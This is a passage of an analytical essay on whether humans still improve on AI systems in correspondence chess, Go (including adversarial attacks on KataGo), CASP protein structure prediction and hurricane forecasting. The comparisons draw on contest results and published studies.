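The draws could mean that people no longer add anything, or a ceiling effect could be hiding what they add, because chess is a draw when both sides play well. We can't tell which from the draw rate, since it rises with the quality of play whether the improvement comes from a person or a machine. Three-quarters of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches (The Spectator, 2022). Engines playing one another from normal positions draw even more often.

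With so many draws, even a clear edge would take hundreds of games to detect. Suppose a team of a person and an engine plays the same engine alone, winning 1.5% of games, losing 0.5% and drawing 98%. The team wins three times as often as it loses but scores only 50.5%, a lead of about 3.5 Elo points. Because only 2% of results differ from a draw, each by half a point, the standard deviation is about 0.5 × √0.02, or 0.07 points a game, and the standard error over n games is 0.07/√n. The lead of 0.005 points a game reaches two standard errors only after about 800 games, almost as many as in six world championship finals. Those finals couldn't be used to measure the team's edge anyway, because every entrant is a person with an engine and none is an engine alone.

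The few decisive games offer some evidence, most of it unfavorable to the human players. One of Edwards's two wins in the final came from a clerical error. In the discussion of the 33rd final, Uri Blass said he would not be surprised if the only win came from a player copying the engine's move incorrectly. As in the freestyle tournaments, an engine playing alone would avoid such mistakes, so by the removal test, removing the person might slightly improve the results.

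There is also some evidence that top-level play can still improve slightly. Edwards blames a lack of computing power for the Russian team's finish near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad. If he is right, players with weaker computers still lose games that better computers would save, and a person's help might save some of them too.

The most direct test would be to enter an engine with no operator, on the same hardware as its opponents, and count its losses. Edwards dismisses the idea that someone could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and says of those who believe it, "let them prove it". But Blass doubted in 2021 that anyone could keep draws below 90% against Stockfish 10, an older version without a neural network, if it had eight hours per move. Nobody seems to have run the test in an ICCF event. If the engine drew every game, that would show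 it needs no person to avoid losing, but a person might still be able to win an extra game. Testing that would require conditions in which wins are possible.

### Trials that could lower the draw rate

One way to get more wins is to start from positions where one side is already better. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running competition between engines, does this, and the ICCF is now trying it. *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* (Bokar, 2025) announced an unrated trial with openings from TCEC. It began in September 2025 with two sections of seven players, all rated at least 2500, who play each opponent twice.

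Harvey Williamson, one of the entrants, told Uski (2025, *ICCF tries to value draws*) that 99% of the games would not be draws. That would end the run of draws, but it would not necessarily show who plays better. If the openings are so lopsided that the favored side always wins, two players who each get that side once will finish 1–1. The useful openings are close to the border between a win and a draw, where a slightly better player can win with the favored side and draw with the other.

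Another possibility is to score draws more finely. In 2015 Nickel proposed giving three-quarters of a point to a player who stalemates the opponent or finishes with a bishop or knight against a bare king. He guessed that this would turn about one draw in ten into a partial win. In 2025 he helped organise a trial of a related system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist who donated the $2,000 in prizes. A win earns 5 points and a loss none. In a draw, a player with more material gets 3 points and the opponent 1. Other draws give each player 2 points.

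The trial began on 15 November 2025 with 13 players, ten of them correspondence grandmasters, and 78 games. The field was stronger than in the last three world championship finals. The trial uses Rutar's points to break ties, and Nickel also wants to see how they affect play. Rutar expected them to discourage White from playing lifeless openings, because White's first-move advantage would be worth more. A reader of Nickel's article predicted instead that players would avoid sacrifices, since they could lose points for giving up material even in a draw. Nickel warned that the first results would take months, and nobody seems to have published any yet.

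An earlier test, a 2024 match between the grandmasters Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland, didn't settle the matter. ChessBase India's *Recap of Day 1* reported that the only two draws by then were equal, so the finer scores had not yet been used.

Even if people did well in the Rutar trial, it would be hard to know why. Programmers have tuned engines to the ordinary rules, under which every draw is worth the same. A person could gain points simply by understanding the new scoring before programmers adapted the engines to it, and Nickel suggested in 2015 that this would help people. The advantage might vanish with the next software update, and we would learn little from it about ordinary chess.

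The Lechenicher SchachServer, another correspondence site, went further in 2022 and hosted tournaments without draws. Black may not castle kingside but wins any game that would otherwise be drawn. Nigel Robson, an entrant, wrote in Kaan's forum thread *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess* that the players' relative strength seemed likely to show in the results, though few games had finished. Larry Kaufman, who works on the engine Komodo, had found these rules almost perfectly balanced a few years earlier. Stronger engines now showed an advantage for White, so he suggested that White be barred from castling queenside.

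Every game under these rules gives one side a full point, so they are better suited than Rutar's scoring to detecting a small difference in skill. But all these trials match people with engines against other people with engines. Adding a few engine-only entries to any of them would test what the person contributes.

### When the period ended

The Lobanov game is the most recent good evidence that a person found something the engines had missed. It suggests that people could still improve on the engines' play until at least 2017, 11 years after Rybka and 20 after Deep Blue. This estimate depends on Edwards's account of a single game, because nobody compared his results with those of his engines playing alone.

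By early 2021 Ham thought people could contribute almost nothing beyond choosing openings, and by 2023 Edwards nearly agreed. Human input most likely stopped having a noticeable effect on results between 2017 and 2023, somewhat later than in live chess. People may still be improving the opening or the long-term plan in games that would be drawn anyway, so it isn't certain that they no longer contribute.

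## Go after AlphaGo

Go programs overtook professional players much faster than chess programs did. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and to capture each other's stones by filling every empty point next to them. The second player receives extra points, normally including a half point, so games are almost never drawn. This should make Go better than correspondence chess for measuring what a person adds to a strong program, since a small edge would show up in wins rather than be lost in draws. However, the best-known events were not designed to measure this.

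### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described this as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. Five months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. The ratings in the table are approximate, read from a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

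| Date | Version | Opponent | Score | Rating of version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui | 5–0 | 3,100 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 3,700 |
| Around New Year 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Top professionals, online | 60–0 | 4,800 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 | 4,800 |
| October 2017 (published) | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 | Over 5,000 after 40 days of training |

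Master was rated about 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee. By the Elo formula, the older version would win about one game in 560 against Master. These ratings depend largely on games between programs, so they may overstate the lead over people. Even so, AlphaGo gained about 1,700 points in the 15 months between Fan Hui's defeat and the Master games. In chess, Stockfish 5 was only 240 points above Rybka 3, which came out six years earlier.

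AlphaGo improved this quickly because it learned from games against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. A search uses those estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the eventual winner more accurately. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Each round adds only a little strength, but a computer can play millions of games, and no programmer has to think of the next improvement.

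Earlier versions had started from games played by people, but AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and started from random moves. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee, and after 40 days it was stronger than Master. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. Silver and Hassabis credit the new training method for most of the gain. Zero also had a simpler design, with one network instead of two, so the score does not isolate the effect of leaving out human games. But the program no longer needed people even as a source of examples.

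### What a partner could have added

The complementarity period in Go, if there was one, most likely began with Lee's defeat in March 2016. His only win, in the fourth game, is the best sign that a person could still have helped AlphaGo at that point. On move 78 Lee wedged a stone into the centre of the board, which AlphaGo's network had rated very unlikely. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was still about 70% then, and it collapsed only around move 87.

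AlphaGo therefore misjudged the position for several turns in a row, which would have given a human partner time to step in. But few of the professionals watching had foreseen Lee's move, so a partner might have missed the danger too. A partner would also have had to leave AlphaGo alone in the other four games, where overriding it would probably have done harm. By early 2017 Master was winning every game, and its mistakes must have been much harder for a person to spot. That leaves less than a year in which a human partner might have helped, in line with the essayist Gwern Branwen's estimate of "a year at best".

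People often cite a May 2017 game at a summit in Wuzhen, China, as an example of teamwork between professionals and AlphaGo. In this Pair Go game, held the day before Ke Jie's last game there, Gu Li and one copy of AlphaGo played Black against Lian Xiao and another copy. Partners took turns to move and could not discuss their plans, according to CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017). After about 30 stones, both professionals began to hesitate for long periods because AlphaGo was making untraditional moves. Lian used up his hour and had to play each remaining move within a minute. He then found a weak spot on the left side of the board and threatened a large group of black stones.

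At one point Gu's AlphaGo offered to resign, but Gu chose to play on. His decision may have been sensible. A losing position against AlphaGo was normally lost, but here a person was choosing half of the opponents' moves and might have let Gu's team back into the game. Gu eventually resigned.

This game could not show whether a person improves AlphaGo's play. Both sides had the same program, so the result is better evidence about how Lian and Gu compare than about how a team compares with a machine alone. The format also forced each professional to choose every second move for his team, whether or not his choice was better than AlphaGo's.

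In the summit's other team event, five leading Chinese professionals played together against AlphaGo, with no AI partner but with a separate board for trying out variations. They also lost by resignation, as the American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) reported.

The Wuzhen summit included no match between a professional using an engine and the same engine alone, and it is unclear whether anyone has held one since. Without such a match, it is hard to tell whether the period when professionals could still improve a strong engine's play lasted most of a year or never existed.

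### A flaw in a program far stronger than people

In 2022 researchers found that KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, could lose to an opponent that plays badly. David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and it learns by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would respond.

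The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

When the researchers repeated the training against the protected version, the new attacker found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

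More search only partly protected KataGo from the attacker, which itself loses to human amateurs. With 4,096 "visits" per move (roughly the number of positions it examines), KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of 1,000 games to the attacker. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and a strong amateur, learned the method from the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

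Self-play, the training method that made Go programs strong so quickly, is probably part of the cause of this weakness. A program that always plays an opponent with its own habits may seldom encounter these rings, so it has little chance to learn to evaluate them.

### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits a move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again.

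Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and tried two defences of their own. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. This tested whether KataGo's usual type of network, which starts from small neighbourhoods of the board and combines them, caused the weakness.

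| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, newer attacks added to training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
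| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row because the researchers trained or retrained one against each repaired program. The rates therefore show what a determined opponent can achieve, not steady progress or decline. One attacker also found a new trick that did not use rings. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, and the attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

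The repairs did make attacks require more resources, and probably made them harder for people to carry out. In March 2024 Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand, but the network was playing without searching ahead. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the method needs more precision as the program searches more and is difficult for people to learn.

A different network design may help. In 2025 Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed transformer layers with the usual kind and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). They measured this on 24 of the original attacker's games, using research networks trained on human play. They did not train a new attacker against the improved network, a test that the earlier repairs had failed.

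KataGo's developers released transformer networks of their own in 2026. *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often. It remains unclear how well they would do against an attacker trained to beat them.

### Finding a flaw and improving ordinary play

These results show that people can find and use a flaw in a very strong program when another machine helps them look for it, but not that a person would improve the program's ordinary play. Wang and colleagues found the weakness in KataGo by training a program to look for one. Players, including professionals, had used KataGo for about three years before the attack was published, and apparently none of them had exploited the weakness.

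The positions also hardly ever matter unless an opponent aims for them. In a ring position, a person who knows the trick is nearly always right (h is close to 100%) and KataGo is nearly always wrong (m is close to zero), so the gain from overrides, r(h − m), is about equal to r, the share of cases in which such a position arises. In ordinary games that share is close to zero, so the person adds almost nothing. Against the attacker, such a position decides nearly every game, so the gain is large. Tseng and colleagues say that novices can easily learn the defence, so even a novice might protect KataGo better than ten million visits did.

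The flaw also makes the match test misleading. If Pelrine and the 2022 version of KataGo had played as a team against the same KataGo alone, the team could have won most of its games with the ring attack, but Pelrine could already do that without KataGo's help. One could even argue that the complementarity period had not begun, because an unaided person could beat the program. A test of ordinary play would have to exclude the attack, or have the team and the engine each play a range of other opponents and compare their scores.

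Without such tricks, KataGo is still clearly ahead of the best player. Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, beat it 2–1 in Seoul in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, in a Korean newspaper). A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values the handicap at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

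Shin lost the first game heavily, then won by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Subtracting the 17-point handicap would turn his wins into losses of 12.5 and 5.5 points, although both sides would have played differently without it. In the second game he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He played alone, so the match does not show whether he could have improved KataGo's moves.

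According to the Chinese report, when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents assume that it has already worked out an answer, and they avoid the fight. A professional partnered with KataGo would have the same reason to trust its strangest moves, including the few that are mistakes.

### What professionals do with engines now

Professionals now train with engines every day but play their tournament games without them, so what they learn shows up in their unaided play. AlphaGo was already influencing human play while it was still competing. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) recounts that Ke Jie opened his first game in Wuzhen by taking a corner point that AlphaGo favoured and people rarely chose. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition and published 50 of its games against itself for players to study.

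In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues looked for AI's effects in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to estimate who would own each point on the board at the end of the game. They then repeatedly added a stone at random and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. When many of these are linked, a single move can affect several fights at once. They call this "strategic tension".

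Tension was fairly steady until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its pre-2008 level. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled than they did before 2016, and their games come close to those of the engine Leela Zero. AlphaGo cannot explain the whole rise, which began eight years before it beat Lee. Higher tension does not necessarily mean better play, since random moves produce even more tension for most of the game.

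Earlier research cited by Cerioli and colleagues links exposure to AI in board games with better and more original moves, but also with players settling on fewer patterns. In their own data, professionals still seem to struggle with more complicated positions. In games that are still balanced, humans err steadily more often late in the middlegame as unfinished fights accumulate, while tournament engines seem to make few errors throughout.

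## Protein structure prediction

Unlike Go, protein structure prediction has a regular contest between people using programs and programs working alone, held every two years since at least 2002.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means computing that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Measuring the shape with X-rays or an electron microscope is slow and expensive. By 2021, laboratories had published about 180,000 structures, less than 0.1% of the number of known sequences, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021).

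### The contest and its two categories

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest that began in 1994. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have measured but not published, or will soon measure. Entrants submit predicted structures, called models, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

The main score for a single protein chain is GDT_TS. A program lays the model over the measured structure and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages, as *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* explains. If 60%, 80%, 92% and 100% of the amino acids fall within the four distances, the model scores 83. Above about 90, the remaining errors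 are often no larger than the uncertainty in the measurement. Some studies instead use the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A value above 0.5 means the overall fold is right.

CASP has two categories of entrant, servers and expert groups. The *Registration Instructions* for 2026 require servers to return their models within 72 hours without human intervention. Expert groups usually have two weeks and may combine human knowledge with any programs they like. In 2006, servers had 48 hours and expert groups usually had three weeks.

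The expert groups' longer deadline makes any lead they have over the servers hard to interpret. They have more computing time and have often been able to study the servers' models before submitting their own. Pearce and Zhang give these as reasons why expert groups often score higher than servers that use similar algorithms. An expert group may also involve no human judgment, because a team can run an automatic program and take the longer deadline. And there are more expert groups than servers (161 against 48 in 2024, by CASP's count), so the best of them would tend to finish ahead through luck alone.

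All of this favours the expert groups, so a win for them is weak evidence that people contributed something. If a server wins despite these advantages, that is strong evidence that people contributed nothing.

### The experts' lead up to 2018

The start of the complementarity period is harder to date here than in chess, because hardly anyone predicts structures without a computer. Pearce and Zhang trace the first published attempt to 1969, when researchers lined up the sequences of two similar proteins by hand and built a wire model of one from the known structure of the other. By the 2000s, expert groups usually started from models made by automated servers, so programs could probably already predict structures better than an unaided person.

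Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) reported in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that expert groups were still more accurate than automated servers in 2006, but that the gap had narrowed substantially over three contests. They also pointed out that expert modelling took far too much effort to repeat for the enormous number of known sequences. Relying on experts was therefore already impractical for most proteins.

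The online game Foldit lets the public try to improve on computed protein structures by changing their shape on screen, and it scores the results. For the 2010 contest, Foldit's *321* (2010) gave players five models from a server called Rosetta, along with the known structure of a related protein that three of those models had used as a template. It came with a warning that this template might not be very good. Players could start from any of the models and change whatever looked wrong to them, so their role was to override the server's models. But the game's score is itself a computer's estimate, so a high score does not prove that a player has moved closer to the real shape.

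By 2018 many groups were using neural networks to predict which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. The precision of the best predictions had risen from 27% in 2014 to 74%. DeepMind's first AlphaFold took part in the 2018 round of CASP, the structure prediction competition.

*Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* compares the expert and server entries that one laboratory submitted in 2018. The expert entry, MULTICOM, had an average TM-score of 0.69 on 104 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold separately), and the best of the laboratory's three servers scored 0.59. The expert entry's lead was 0.04 on easy domains, where a close relative with a known structure could serve as a template, and 0.19 on domains with no usable template. People could help most where the programs were weakest, as expected from the override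 formula, though extra time and access to other servers' models may account for some or all of the lead.

### AlphaFold 2 and the end of the period for single chains

AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. The table gives average TM-scores from *Protein Structure Prediction* for AlphaFold 2, the next-best expert group and the best server.

| Type of target | Targets | AlphaFold 2 | Next expert group (Baker) | Best server (Zhang) |
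|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Easy, good template | 22 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Hard, poor template | 28 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Borderline | 14 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| No template | 23 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Excluding AlphaFold 2, the best expert group led the best server by 0.04 overall but trailed it slightly on easy targets. AlphaFold 2 led that expert group by 0.17, a larger lead than MULTICOM's expert entry had held over its own server two years earlier.

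AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4, and John Moult, CASP's founder, told the closing session that the problem was solved for single protein chains. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that during the contest Nick Grishin, an assessor, said the anonymous group behind these predictions had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. A laboratory then provided a cell-membrane receptor from a single-celled organism as a further test. AlphaFold 2 scored about 80 on it, and the next-best groups scored about 55.

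AlphaFold 2 first collects related sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. If a change at one position tends to come with a change at another, the two amino acids probably touch in the folded protein. Most earlier programs used such clues to estimate distances between amino acids, then ran a separate simulation to find a shape that fitted them, whereas AlphaFold 2's network produces the shape directly.

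One part of the network passes information back and forth between the alignment and a table of all pairs of amino acids. It processes the pairs in groups of three, since the distances between any three points must form a triangle. A second part places each amino acid in space. The network then feeds its result back in as input several times to refine it.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 as an expert group, so its staff had the longer deadline and could adjust the models by hand. The 2020 result therefore belongs to a team of people with a program, and we can't separate their contributions from the scores alone. Later results suggest that the program needed little help. In 2024 the ColabFold server ran AlphaFold 2 automatically and had the same median score on single chains as the AlphaFold 3 server, though ColabFold produced more poor models.

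The 2024 contest also gives the clearest evidence that the period of human usefulness had ended for single chains. The highest-scoring group by GDT_TS was Yang-Server, an automatic entry, even though the expert groups had a longer deadline. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes this as unusual, because methods with human input had done better for much of CASP's history.

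There is a ceiling effect here too. Accuracy improved slightly from 2020 to 2022 and hardly at all from 2022 to 2024, probably because most predicted structures already agreed with the measurements as closely as the measurements allow. But some proteins, most of them over 500 amino acids long, still scored below 90. An expert who could reliably correct those predictions would have raised a group's average above Yang-Server's, and no group did that.

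The period for single chains therefore ended between 2018 and 2024, most likely in 2020. Counting from 2006, when programs were probably already ahead of unaided people, it lasted 12 to 18 years, most likely 14, or longer if it began before 2006. If MULTICOM's lead in 2018 came entirely from its extra time and information, the period could have ended before AlphaFold 2 appeared.

### Complexes, RNA, drug molecules and changing shapes

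Many proteins work only when attached to other molecules, and some switch between several shapes. CASP tests these parts of the task separately, and the 2024 results differ a great deal between them:

| Part of the task | Accuracy in 2024 | Did expert groups beat automatic predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Single protein chains | At the limit of measurement for most proteins | No, a server scored highest |
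| Complexes of several proteins | Leading groups got slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy | Depends on the score and on which server one compares |
| RNA | Poor unless a related structure was known | Yes, by a small margin |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | About half of AlphaFold 3's models accurate enough for drug chemists | No, AlphaFold 3 beat every group |
| Proteins and RNA with several shapes | Accurate new shapes for one target in ten | Too few good models to tell |

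For protein complexes, the large improvement came in 2022, when groups adapted AlphaFold to them. In 2024 the leading groups still did significantly better than AlphaFold with its default settings, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. It ranks the MULTICOM entries and an expert group, Kiharalab, highest when it counts the best of the five models each group may submit per target. Their lead shrinks when only the first model counts. Kryshtafovych and colleagues instead scored how accurately the models predicted which amino acids touch across the boundary between two proteins, and the best single group was again Yang-Server.

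Kiharalab also entered a server, so its expert group can be compared with its own automated method. *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* reports average DockQ scores, which rate predicted complexes from 0 to 1, of 0.626 for the expert group and 0.542 for the server. The expert group did better on 21 of 33 targets. But it used AlphaFold 3 and richer alignments as well as inspecting models by eye, while the server used only AlphaFold 2 with a standard alignment. The expert group outscored the AlphaFold 3 server, run on its default settings, on only 17 of the 33 targets. Much of the group's lead over Kiharalab's own server may therefore have come from newer software.

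Complexes of an antibody with its target were harder to predict. The immune system makes new antibodies within a person's lifetime, so the two have not evolved together, and an alignment offers few clues about where they touch. The most successful group, kozakovvajda, used a physics-based program to propose many ways of fitting the molecules together, then refined them with versions of AlphaFold. It still did poorly on three of eight complexes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell how much the physics-based program had contributed.

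The strongest evidence that human guidance still mattered in 2024 comes from RNA. The assessors measured how far predictions improved on the most similar structure already known. Before 2024, servers did worse on average than copying that structure, by 0.067 on a TM-type scale. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* reports that in 2024 servers did better than copying by 0.022, while the best predictions from all groups did better by 0.060. There are more expert groups than servers, so part of that gap could be luck.

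Laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so neural networks have little data to learn from. Vfold, the best group at predicting RNA structures in 2024, combined a traditional physics-based method with AlphaFold 3. Programs may not yet be good enough at this for a complementarity period to have begun.

For small molecules, which include most drugs, people had no such advantage. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 as a control, and it comfortably beat every group at predicting how a molecule sits in a protein. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, roughly the accuracy a chemist would want before deciding which molecule to make next. It also failed badly on some targets, and for most of these at least one other group had a good model. Someone who recognised these failures could have beaten AlphaFold 3 by switching to another group's model, but no group did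 so consistently enough to win. Predictions of how tightly a molecule binds were poor, and giving entrants the measured structures did not improve them.

No method did well on proteins that change shape. The assessors counted partial successes on five of the ten targets with two or more distinct shapes, and only one of those gave an accurate model of a shape that was not already known. In another test, entrants had to predict the range of positions taken by a flexible link between two parts of a protein. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both sets of measurements.

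### What the experts did, and how much of it servers now do

Most of the successful groups in 2024 built on AlphaFold. They improved its results mainly by giving it better alignments, having it produce many more models, and choosing well among them. Some also gave it only part of a sequence, or worked out how many copies of each chain a complex contained. Many groups could get that number right for about 70% of the complexes, usually from a related complex.

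Servers can do much of this too. Yang-Server focused mainly on building alignments, without human intervention on individual proteins. Producing more models mainly takes computing power. In 2024, the MassiveFold project generated about 8,040 models for each of many targets and gave them to all entrants. This helped some weaker groups but did not generally improve the best results, so a lack of models was probably no longer limiting the leaders.

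Choosing among the candidate models was harder. For single chains, the model chosen by AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates was typically only 0.02 below the best available, on a local accuracy score from 0 to 1. The model chosen by the best methods from other groups was typically about 0.05 below. A person who used one of those methods instead of AlphaFold 2's estimates would usually have ended up with a worse model.

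For protein complexes, even the best entrant did slightly worse than a simple rule that picks the model most similar to all the others. But in nearly every case, at least one group picked a model close to the best, so a person or program with better judgment could improve on these results.

The first results from the 2026 contest suggest that programs are taking over more of the work of choosing between candidate models. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin entered a system called EnsembleFold, which expands the evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel, then evaluates the candidates and selects the final model. Mao and Yang (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the team came first on single chains, protein complexes overall, immune complexes and predicting the number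 of copies of each chain.

For complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA, the team came first among servers, which suggests at least one expert group did better. The report relies on the supercomputer centre's own announcement and gives ranks, but has no scores or information on whether anyone adjusted individual models by hand. If nobody did, an automatic system has caught up with the expert groups on immune complexes, which CASP had described as a major failure area for deep learning.

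General-purpose AI agents cannot yet fully replace the experts who run these tools. In December 2026, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether coding agents could predict protein structures from sequences. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. When they had made several attempts at a protein, they chose among those attempts barely better than chance.

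### What structural biologists do now

Structural biologists still have work to do. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries offered 103 newly measured structures for the 2024 contest. CASP scores programs against these structures, and developers later train new programs on them. Predictions now also help researchers measure structures. Crystallographers can use a predicted model as a first guess when they interpret X-ray data, and in 2024 predicted models helped an assessor suggest corrections to three measured structures.

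The number of people trying to predict structures has also grown. CASP had 195 registered expert groups during the 2026 season, up from 161 in 2024, and 74 registered servers, up from 48. Registrations are only a rough guide to how many people work in a field, and participation fell in CAPRI, a smaller contest that tests predictions of how molecules bind. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era* reports that CAPRI had 40 human groups in its rounds before AlphaFold and 31 in those after it.

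Researchers have moved to the problems that programs handle badly. CASP (2026) gave immune complexes their own category and limited its single-protein targets to difficult kinds, such as membrane proteins and very large proteins. It also stopped asking outside groups to judge the accuracy of single-protein models. Some experimentalists are now producing data to train better programs. For example, the British project OpenBind aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins with small molecules within five years, nearly three times the number of protein structures that laboratories had published by 2021.

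## Hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours while a storm is active. It archives its official forecasts and the output of the computer models its forecasters consulted, then scores both after the season, so anyone can check whether the forecasters improved on the models.

### How the Center makes and scores a forecast

An official forecast gives the position of the storm's centre (its track) and its maximum sustained wind (its intensity) at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. Forecasters start with dynamical models, which solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, and statistical models, which rely on how past storms behaved. A consensus program then combines the forecasts of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. A corrected consensus such as the Center's HCCA gives more weight to models that have done well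 and adjusts for each one's usual bias. The forecaster compares the model and consensus forecasts with satellite and aircraft observations and decides on the official track and intensity.

The large models run too slowly for forecasters to use their latest output directly. The official forecast that starts at 12:00 UTC comes out at 15:00, but the main American model finishes at about 16:00. Forecasters therefore use its previous run, which a program shifts to match the storm's latest position and strength. The Center scores these shifted versions, so when a model beats the official forecast, the forecaster could usually have copied it.

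Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, define track error as the distance between the forecast position and the "best track", the Center's own reconstruction of the storm's path afterwards. Some storms are harder to predict than others, so they also compute skill, the percentage improvement over a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline's error − forecast's error) / baseline's error

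The baseline for track is CLIPER5, which uses the storm's recent motion and how past storms moved, but no data on the current atmosphere. In 2025 the average error of official two-day Atlantic track forecasts was 53.4 nautical miles (99 km), and CLIPER5's was 190.6, so the skill was 72%. Intensity error is the difference between forecast and actual wind speed, in knots, and has a similar baseline.

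### When models overtook unaided forecasters

The start of the complementarity period is hard to date because the National Hurricane Center has hardly any record of forecasts made without computer guidance. The archive in its *Forecast Verification* goes back to 1970, and the original CLIPER program dates from 1972, so forecasters have had some computer guidance for almost all the years the archive covers.

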